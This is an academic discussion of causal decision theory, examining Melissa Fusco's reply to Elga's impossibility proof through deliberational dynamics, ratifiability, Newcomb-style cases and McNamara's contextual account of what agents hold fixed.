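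These rules assume that an agent who finds one act better than another should become more confident that she will do the better one. Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, likes Skyrms's general picture but asks why this response is reasonable and how large the change should be. An agent who expects to act on her expected utilities has some reason to respond this way, but it is less clear that her reasons ever favor one of Skyrms's rules over another. Fusco can leave that undecided, because she only needs the two sets of credences to move apart, at whatever speed.

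### What the proof leaves open

Elga proves that no single credence function, used at the moment of choice in both problems, supports A1 in Betting on the Laws and A2 in Newcomb on the Past. Fusco accepts this, but she thinks the case against CDT requires the stronger claim that no agent who starts from a single prior can reach both verdicts. That claim does not follow if the agent's credences can change between meeting a problem and acting.

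Fusco replies that the prizes can change the agent's credences. In Betting on the Laws, the agent may become more confident of A1, and therefore of H. In Newcomb on the Past, she becomes more confident of A2, and therefore that H is false. In both cases, she maximizes causal expected utility by the credences she has when she acts. The New Jersey agent is the model for this, but the match with Elga's cases is open to question, because that agent's prior already favors staying in the first problem and already favors going in the second.

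Elga's setup gives the agent one credence function and two sets of values. He concedes in a footnote that the agent must therefore be ignorant of or mistaken about her own values in at least one of the problems. He suggests that perhaps rationality requires people to maximize expected utility even when they do not fully know what they value, or perhaps the agent's credences should range over possibilities that don't specify her values. Fusco takes Elga to be acknowledging there that a reply like hers could block the proof. But she finds it odd to describe the weak point as ignorance of one's values. On her view, adapting to the prizes on offer is just part of making a decision.

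A defender of the proof could insist that the agent faces both bets at once and settles both with a single hand movement. Fusco grants that nobody can be nearly certain both of staying in Hoboken and of leaving it. But an agent who faces both New Jersey problems at once has a single new problem, whose payoffs are the sums of the original payoffs.

| | Hoboken predicted | Secaucus predicted |
|---|---|---|
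| Stay in Hoboken | $30 | $0 |
| Go to Secaucus | $25 | $20 |

At a credence of 0.25 in going, staying is worth $22.50 and going is worth $23.75, so under Skyrms's dynamics she ends up going to Secaucus. If she had started at 0.1, staying would have been worth $27 and going $24.50, and she would have stayed. Neither act dominates the other, so this is not a Newcomb problem, and a causal decision theorist can accept either result without giving up two-boxing.

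The same goes for Elga's pair. Suppose the agent wins a prize k for a correct bet on D and receives T for keeping her hand down. If D is true, she gains T but loses k by keeping it down, so A2 dominates A1 only if T is larger than k. If T is $1,000 and k is $100, the dominance argument still applies and she keeps her hand down. If k is $2,000 instead, the argument no longer applies, and Fusco sees an ordinary tradeoff between $2,000 that the agent is nearly sure to win by raising her hand and $1,000 that she is certain to get by keeping it down. The large prize M plays no part in this tradeoff, because nothing she does now can affect whether she gets it.

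### Fusco's departure from Skyrms

Skyrms's dynamics are enough for the reply, but Fusco does not entirely accept them. In Nice Choices they keep the agent in Hoboken for $10 when she could have gone to Secaucus for $15, only because she started out expecting to stay. If s is her credence in going, the value of the status quo is $15s² + $10(1 − s)², which is about $6.56 at her prior. This value rises to $10 as s falls to zero. If s rises instead, the value first falls to $6, at s = 0.4, and then climbs to $15. Skyrms's deliberator only changes her credence in the direction that immediately raises the value, so she moves toward staying and never reaches the $15.

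Fusco drops that restriction. Her agent may board the bus, accept a lower expected utility for part of the way, and arrive in Secaucus confident that she chose well. She may also stay at home. The only requirement left is that her act be ratifiable. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines this idea of Jeffrey's precisely. Let U(B | A) be the causal expected utility that act B would have if the agent conditioned on doing A. Then A is ratifiable if and only if

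U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every available act B.

In Nice Choices, if the agent conditions on staying, staying is worth $10 and going is worth nothing. If she conditions on going, going is worth $15 and staying is worth nothing. Both acts are therefore ratifiable, as they are in the combined problem. In Newcomb in New Jersey, only going is ratifiable, because conditional on staying she would get $20 by staying and $25 by going. So Fusco's theory also differs from EDT, which requires going in Nice Choices ($15 against $10 for staying) and staying in Newcomb in New Jersey ($20 against $5 for going).

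Schwarz discusses a stricter "look-and-leap" rule, which tells the agent to choose the ratifiable act with the highest expected utility conditional on itself. The rule would require Fusco's agent to go to Secaucus. Schwarz thinks agents who follow this rule generally do better than Skyrms's deliberators, but he notes that the rule-followers' beliefs do not seem to change in response to evidence. Fusco's agent has a similar problem until her credence in going reaches 0.4. Up to that point, she becomes more confident that she will do something she currently considers worse, and her expected utilities do not explain why.

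Fusco answers that an agent can raise her confidence in any of her options at will, even if she is certain that deterministic laws have settled where she will go and that one of the two trips therefore has no chance of happening. The agent can still choose which trip she justifiably believes is impossible. If she could not, Fusco would share Joyce's doubt that the agent is making a decision at all. Fusco's reply depends heavily on this assumption, because an agent who cannot shift her expectations against her current estimate of what is best cannot use the permission to go to Secaucus.

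Fusco is unsure how far she disagrees with Skyrms. Many of his rules come from evolutionary game theory, where the starting point represents the proportions of different strategies in a population and natural selection can only work locally. A person making a single choice isn't constrained in this way.

Fusco lists Brad Armendt among the causal decision theorists who favor ratifiability, but he does not quite belong there. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) argues that CDT evaluates acts by the agent's credences at the moment she stops deliberating, whether or not she has reached an equilibrium. On his view, the New Jersey agent should stay in Hoboken if she has to choose immediately, but she should go if her credence in going has risen above 0.4. His view also lets the credences she acts on differ from her prior, so a causal decision theorist can use Fusco's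 distinction without requiring ratifiability.

That is useful because in some problems no pure act, meaning one without randomizing, is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, conditional on going to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus is worth 10. Conditional on going to Damascus, the values are reversed. Fusco tells the agent to choose a ratifiable act "if possible", and says that in such cases whether it is possible depends on whether the agent can perform mixed acts, such as letting a coin decide. A fair coin would solve the traveler's problem if Death could not foresee how it would land.

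But perhaps he can. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, imagines that Death foresees 60 percent of straightforward choices and every act that results from indecision. Choosing a city outright gives the traveler a 40 percent chance of survival, and remaining undecided gives her none. Yet whichever city she chooses, she will think the other would have given her 60 percent. Schwarz considers whether everything is forbidden, decision theory has no answer, the answer is indeterminate, or some fallback rule applies, but he does not settle on any of these. As a fallback, Skyrms had proposed that agents who can see that no act is ratifiable may as well choose the one with the highest current expected utility. For the traveler with her original credences, that is Aleppo. But this gives her starting point the authority that Fusco denies it in Nice Choices.

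Ratifiability can also single out a bad act. Schwarz illustrates this objection, which Skyrms raised in 1984, with a black box and a white box. If a nearly perfect predictor forecast that the agent would open the black box, the black box contains $2 and the white box $1,000,000. If the predictor forecast that she would open the white box, the white box contains $1 and the black box $1,000. She can also open neither box and receive one cent, and if the predictor forecast that, both boxes are empty. Whichever box she opens, she will think she should have opened the other. Opening neither is therefore the only ratifiable pure act, although she can be almost certain of getting at least a dollar if she opens a box. Schwarz tentatively proposes counting being undecided between the two boxes as a further option, which is ratifiable and worth much more than a cent. Fusco's rule gives the same result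 only if the agent can perform mixed acts.

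## Whether the reply defeats the proof

Fusco is right that an agent's credences can change between first facing a problem and acting. But this helps CDT only if the changes lead the agent to A1 in Betting on the Laws and to A2 in Newcomb on the Past. Fusco grants the first verdict for the sake of argument and does not calculate the expected utilities that would produce it. She relies on the New Jersey cases to show how an agent could reach that verdict.

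### From New Jersey to the laws of nature

In Nice Choices, the New Jersey agent's prior already favors staying, and in Newcomb in New Jersey it already favors going, so she could reach both verdicts without deliberating. Any credence below 0.4 in going to Secaucus would favor the same options.

Fusco says that no rational agent can reach both verdicts with the same credences. She argues that an agent who has deliberated about Newcomb in New Jersey is nearly certain of going to Secaucus, and that in Nice Choices those credences would not support staying. Her claim holds for the agent's final credences but not for the prior, whereas Elga's proof covers every credence function. The New Jersey pair therefore does not reproduce the impossibility that Fusco wants to get around.

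The two pairs differ because Dolly could make a mistake. When the agent supposes that she goes to Secaucus, she keeps her credence of 0.75 that Dolly predicted Hoboken, so on that supposition Dolly was probably wrong. The agent thinks Dolly hardly ever errs, but she can suppose without contradiction that Dolly did. A true law has no exceptions, which is why Elga's table contains two zeros.

Suppose D were only the claim that the predictor is Dolly, and H only the claim that Dolly forecast a raised hand. An agent who was 90 percent sure of D could then hold fixed the predictor's identity and forecast. She would bet on Dolly, by 0.9 to 0.1, and keep her hand down in the Newcomb problem, again without changing her prior. The difficulty arises only when real laws replace Dolly.

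### Changing the credences under one rule

Elga proved, in an argument he credits in spirit to Toby Solomon, that an agent who is confident in D cannot hold both H and D fixed. She could still hold one of them fixed. We can easily check whether holding either one fixed gives both verdicts once her credences can change. The check uses only the two zeros, and it applies to any credences she might reach by deliberating.

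Suppose first that she holds the past fixed, so that her credence in H is P(H) whichever act she supposes. In Betting on the Laws, A1 wins if D is true. On the supposition of A1, D can be true only if H is, so

P_A1(D) ≤ P_A1(H) = P(H).

A2 wins if D is false. On the supposition of A2, D must be false if H is true, so

P_A2(not-D) ≥ P_A2(H) = P(H).

A1 therefore wins with probability at most P(H), and A2 with probability at least P(H), so A1 can at best tie with A2. Becoming more confident of A1 does not change this, because it raises P(H), which is both the upper bound for A1 and the lower bound for A2.

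For example, an agent might be 90 percent confident in D whichever act she considers and think H is as likely as not if D is false. Once she is certain that she will raise her hand, her credence in D is 0.90 and her credence in H is 0.95. Supposing that she raises it changes neither credence, so endorsing D wins with probability 0.90. If she supposes that she keeps her hand down, her credence in H stays at 0.95, and D is false whenever H is true and her hand is down. Denying D therefore wins with probability at least 0.95. Even when she is certain that she will endorse D, she thinks she would do better to deny it. A1 is not ratifiable for her, so neither Skyrms's version of CDT nor Fusco's can recommend it.

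Now suppose she holds the laws fixed. Betting on the Laws is then easy, since endorsing D wins with probability 0.9 and denying it wins with probability 0.1. But in Newcomb on the Past, she must be at least 0.9 confident in H supposing A1, because D and A1 entail H. Supposing A2, she can be at most 0.1 confident in H, because D and A2 entail that H is false. Raising her hand is therefore worth at least 0.9M, and keeping it down is worth at most 0.1M + T, so raising it is better whenever M is more than 1.25 times T. With prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000, raising her hand is worth at least $900,000 and keeping it down is worth at most $101,000.

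Her credence in each act does not enter this calculation. It could matter only if she took keeping her hand down as strong evidence against D, so that her confidence in D fell to about one half as she became surer of A2. Elga's case gives her no reason to treat the act as such evidence.

Some stranger rules hold neither the past nor the laws fixed throughout. On one such rule, if an agent in fact raises her hand, the past would have been different had she not raised it. If she in fact keeps her hand down, the laws would have been different had she raised it. With the same credences about D and H as before, endorsing D is better once she is more than one-ninth confident of raising her hand. In Newcomb on the Past, keeping her hand down is better only if she is about 99.9 percent sure that she will keep it down. An agent could then reach both verdicts by changing her credences. But both acts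 would be ratifiable in both problems, so the theory would permit the two verdicts without requiring either, whereas Bet and Two-box are claims about what the agent should do. The rule also violates the Constraint on Imaging for both the past and the laws, and it is hard to see what would justify it apart from the result.

### What Fusco can say in reply

Fusco could object that she never chose between the past and the laws. She applies the Constraint on Imaging to the states that matter in each problem, namely whether D is true in Betting on the Laws and whether H is true in Newcomb on the Past. She remarks that a causal decision theorist who favors A1 in the first problem presumably thinks her own acts make no suppositional difference to D.

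If the agent holds D fixed in the first problem and H fixed in the second, she does reach both verdicts, but she reaches them with her prior credences. Before she deliberates, endorsing D already wins by 0.9 to 0.1, and keeping her hand down is already better by T. Her change of credence adds nothing, and the difference between the two cases comes from what she holds fixed. Meacham and Register suggested this approach to Elga, who thought the general rule it needs would be hard to state.

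Fusco could also withdraw the two zeros, which she says she accepted only to engage with Elga's argument. The agent could then hold both H and D fixed, as in the proposals that use impossible worlds, and would again reach both verdicts from her prior. But Fusco herself suggests a good argument for keeping the zeros. The description of the case entails that there is no chance of D and H both being true while the agent keeps her hand down. Someone who treats objective chance as an expert, matching her credences to what she knows of the chances, should therefore give that combination zero credence under any supposition.

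A third answer is that CDT does not have to settle what would have been different. Suppose determinism is true and someone did not blink. Dorr asks whether the past or the laws would have been different if she had. A referee raised a related question with Fusco. If the agent's acts make no difference to D, they seem to have to make a difference to H, and vice versa. The same appears to hold for what is in her power to change. Fusco does not deny these claims, but she says her theory is not committed to them because it is not committed to either answer to Dorr's question being true in a substantive sense.

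To show that she can do without them, Fusco describes a deterministic version of Nice Choices in New Jersey. The agent is certain that the predictor used the true deterministic theory. She is therefore certain that one of her options, staying in Hoboken or going to Secaucus, has no chance of happening, though she doesn't know which. She can still begin with intermediate credences in both, regard the prediction as independent of what she does, and update by Jeffrey conditioning as she makes up her mind. The expected utilities change with her credences as they did before, and she can get advice from CDT without settling what the past or the laws would have been.

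The example supports a limited kind of neutrality. Its prizes all depend on the prediction, not the laws. When the agent supposes that she goes to Secaucus although the true theory predicted Hoboken, she is supposing either different laws or an impossibility. She doesn't have to decide which, since her winnings are the same either way. In Betting on the Laws, her winnings depend on which she supposes. There, an agent who holds the past fixed denies D and one who holds the laws fixed endorses it, so CDT can't advise her until it specifies which to hold fixed.

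Fusco connects this neutrality with Joyce's advice to assume that determinism is false, which she takes to mean ignoring the table's columns in which D is true. She thinks this advice is correct on a "hard" construal of determinism, and suspects that her own theory is another way of making the same point. She adds that the agent can choose which of the acts she justifiably believes to be possible.

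The two views differ on Elga's first problem, though. If the agent ignores the column in which D is true, only the column in which D is false remains, and there she wins by denying D. So if she applies Joyce's advice in this way, she denies a theory she believes, which is the verdict Fusco wants to avoid. The agent's freedom to choose what she believes possible may answer Joyce's doubt about whether she is making a decision, but it doesn't determine what she should hold fixed when she makes it. Although it lets her raise or lower her credence in each act, A1 does not beat A2 at any such credence when the past is held fixed.

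### McNamara's contextual theory

McNamara (2024) proposes a theory of what an agent should hold fixed. He starts from the observation that people assess counterfactuals differently in different contexts. In one of his examples, credited to Sidney Morgenbesser, someone declines a bet that a coin already in the air will land heads, and it does. Most people agree that she would have won if she had accepted. They hold the result of the toss fixed, although it comes after her refusal, because her refusal did not affect it. They do not agree that she would have won if someone had tossed a different coin, since the choice of coin does affect the result.

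McNamara uses a question, such as how the coin landed, to represent what people hold fixed. The question divides the possibilities into groups, one for each answer, and the nearest world in which the agent acts otherwise must be in the same group as the actual world. For a question to be suitable in a decision, its answers must be causally independent of the agent's acts, each answer must be compatible with every act, and each answer together with an act must determine the outcome.

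In Betting on the Laws, the agent holds fixed whether D is true and endorses D. She takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because she holds fixed how much money is in the opaque box.

In Betting on the Past, Ahmed's table divides the possibilities by whether Q, the proposition about the distant past, is true. McNamara gives a second table with the same payoffs. In it, the truth of D is a single state, because if D is true, Suzie is certain to win $1 with Bet 2 and lose $1 with Bet 1.

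| | D is true | Q true, D false | Q false, D false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | +$1 | −$10 |

Bet 1 dominates in Ahmed's table but not in this one, where anyone confident in D should take Bet 2. McNamara points out that Ahmed regarded a table of this kind as equally accurate. Suzie cannot hold the answers to both questions fixed, because Q and D together rule out Bet 1. McNamara therefore replaces the two questions with the most detailed question that is coarser than both. Here that question is trivial, meaning it has only one answer, so Suzie holds neither Q nor D fixed. He then uses recent results about the probabilities of conditionals to show that his theory agrees with EDT whenever the question is trivial. On both theories, Bet 2 is worth about $1 and Bet 1 about −$1.

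The same two questions arise in Newcomb on the Past, so McNamara's agent raises her hand there. McNamara rejects Elga's claim that the dominance argument applies as much to such cases as to Newcomb's problem. He thinks taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is better on every admissible reading of the counterfactuals, whereas the dominant act in the deterministic case is better on only some of them. His theory therefore satisfies Bet and violates Two-box. This is half of what Fusco needs, because she also wants the agent to hold the past fixed in Newcomb on the Past.

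Fusco could argue that McNamara's treatment of backtracking counts against holding D fixed in Newcomb on the Past. He sets aside backtracking counterfactuals, such as the claim that Fred would have jumped only if there had been a net. For the same reason, he does not let the agent in Newcomb's problem hold fixed whether the predictor is accurate, since the contents of the box would then vary with her choice. But holding D fixed in Newcomb on the Past makes the state of the world in 1900 vary with her choice, which looks just as much like backtracking. McNamara does have a further reason for treating the cases differently. The agent in Newcomb's problem has the power to make the prediction wrong, so its accuracy depends causally on her act, while the laws do not. This explains why D can be part of a suitable question, but not why a causal decision theorist should let the past vary in order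 to hold D fixed.

### Problems that combine both bets

Even if Fusco adopted a rule that held the laws fixed in one problem and the past fixed in the other, she would still face Elga's worry about hybrid problems, such as her own combined version of Elga's two bets. In that problem, the million should play no part. A prize k of $2,000 for a correct bet on D can outweigh the $1,000 bonus for keeping her hand down, but a prize of $100 cannot.

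If the agent holds the past fixed, keeping her hand down is better for every value of k. She is at least as likely to win k that way, is equally confident of getting the million, and also gets the $1,000. Fusco describes an agent who initially thinks that D predicts a lowered hand, and says that raising it would probably gain her nothing extra. That is correct if the prediction stays fixed and D turns out false. But by the same reasoning, once the agent is confident that D predicts a raised hand, she should think that lowering it would probably make D false and win her both the $1,000 and the $2,000.

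If she holds the laws fixed instead, she should raise her hand for either value of k. Supposing that she raises it makes the million far more likely, and neither the bonus nor the bet on D is large enough to matter. Fusco's two verdicts require the agent, within a single decision, to hold D fixed when she considers k and H fixed when she considers the million. She could do this with Dolly as the predictor, but the two zeros prevent it when the laws are deterministic.

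McNamara's conditions give an answer here. Whether H is true no longer settles the outcome of each act, because the payoffs also depend on D. But the question behind his second table still meets all three conditions, so the agent holds D fixed. If she is 90 percent confident in D and thinks H is 50 percent likely if D is false, then with a prize k of $100, raising her hand is worth $950,090 and keeping it down is worth $51,010. So McNamara's theory can handle at least this hybrid, but it does so by giving the million the importance that Fusco says it should not have.

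### Elga's footnote and later work

Elga's footnote on ignorance of one's own values does not remove the difficulty. He suggests that an agent's credences might leave out what she values. Fusco says she does not know how to state deliberational dynamics for such an agent, and she doubts that expected utility could guide one. Suppose an agent knows that she will get a coffee roll if she raises her arm and a Boston Kreme doughnut if she does not, but has no information about how much she values either. It is unclear what the theory could require of her. Fusco finds the situation more familiar if the agent at least has expectations about their value. The footnote bears on whether the agent must have the same credences in both problems, but the limits on A1 and A2 remain even if she need not.

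*The Philosopher's Annual* chose Fusco's article as one of the ten best of 2023 (Columbia University, *Professor Melissa Fusco Selected for The Philosopher's Annual's 2023 Ten Best Articles*, 2024). A search found no replies published between 2023 and 2026 that address her argument directly.

Fusco's argument assumes that agents conditionalize on their own acts, as causal decision theorists normally do. She has since asked whether they should, in *Imaging and the diachronic Dutch Book*, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming. On a less popular view that she discusses, conditionalizing is the right response to learning that something is so, and imaging is the right response to making it so. If the traveler to Aleppo followed that view, setting out would not change her opinion about what is written in Death's appointment book. In Elga's problems, an agent who held the past fixed could become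 sure of raising her hand without becoming any more confident of H, and her credences about the past would no longer diverge as Fusco's reply requires.
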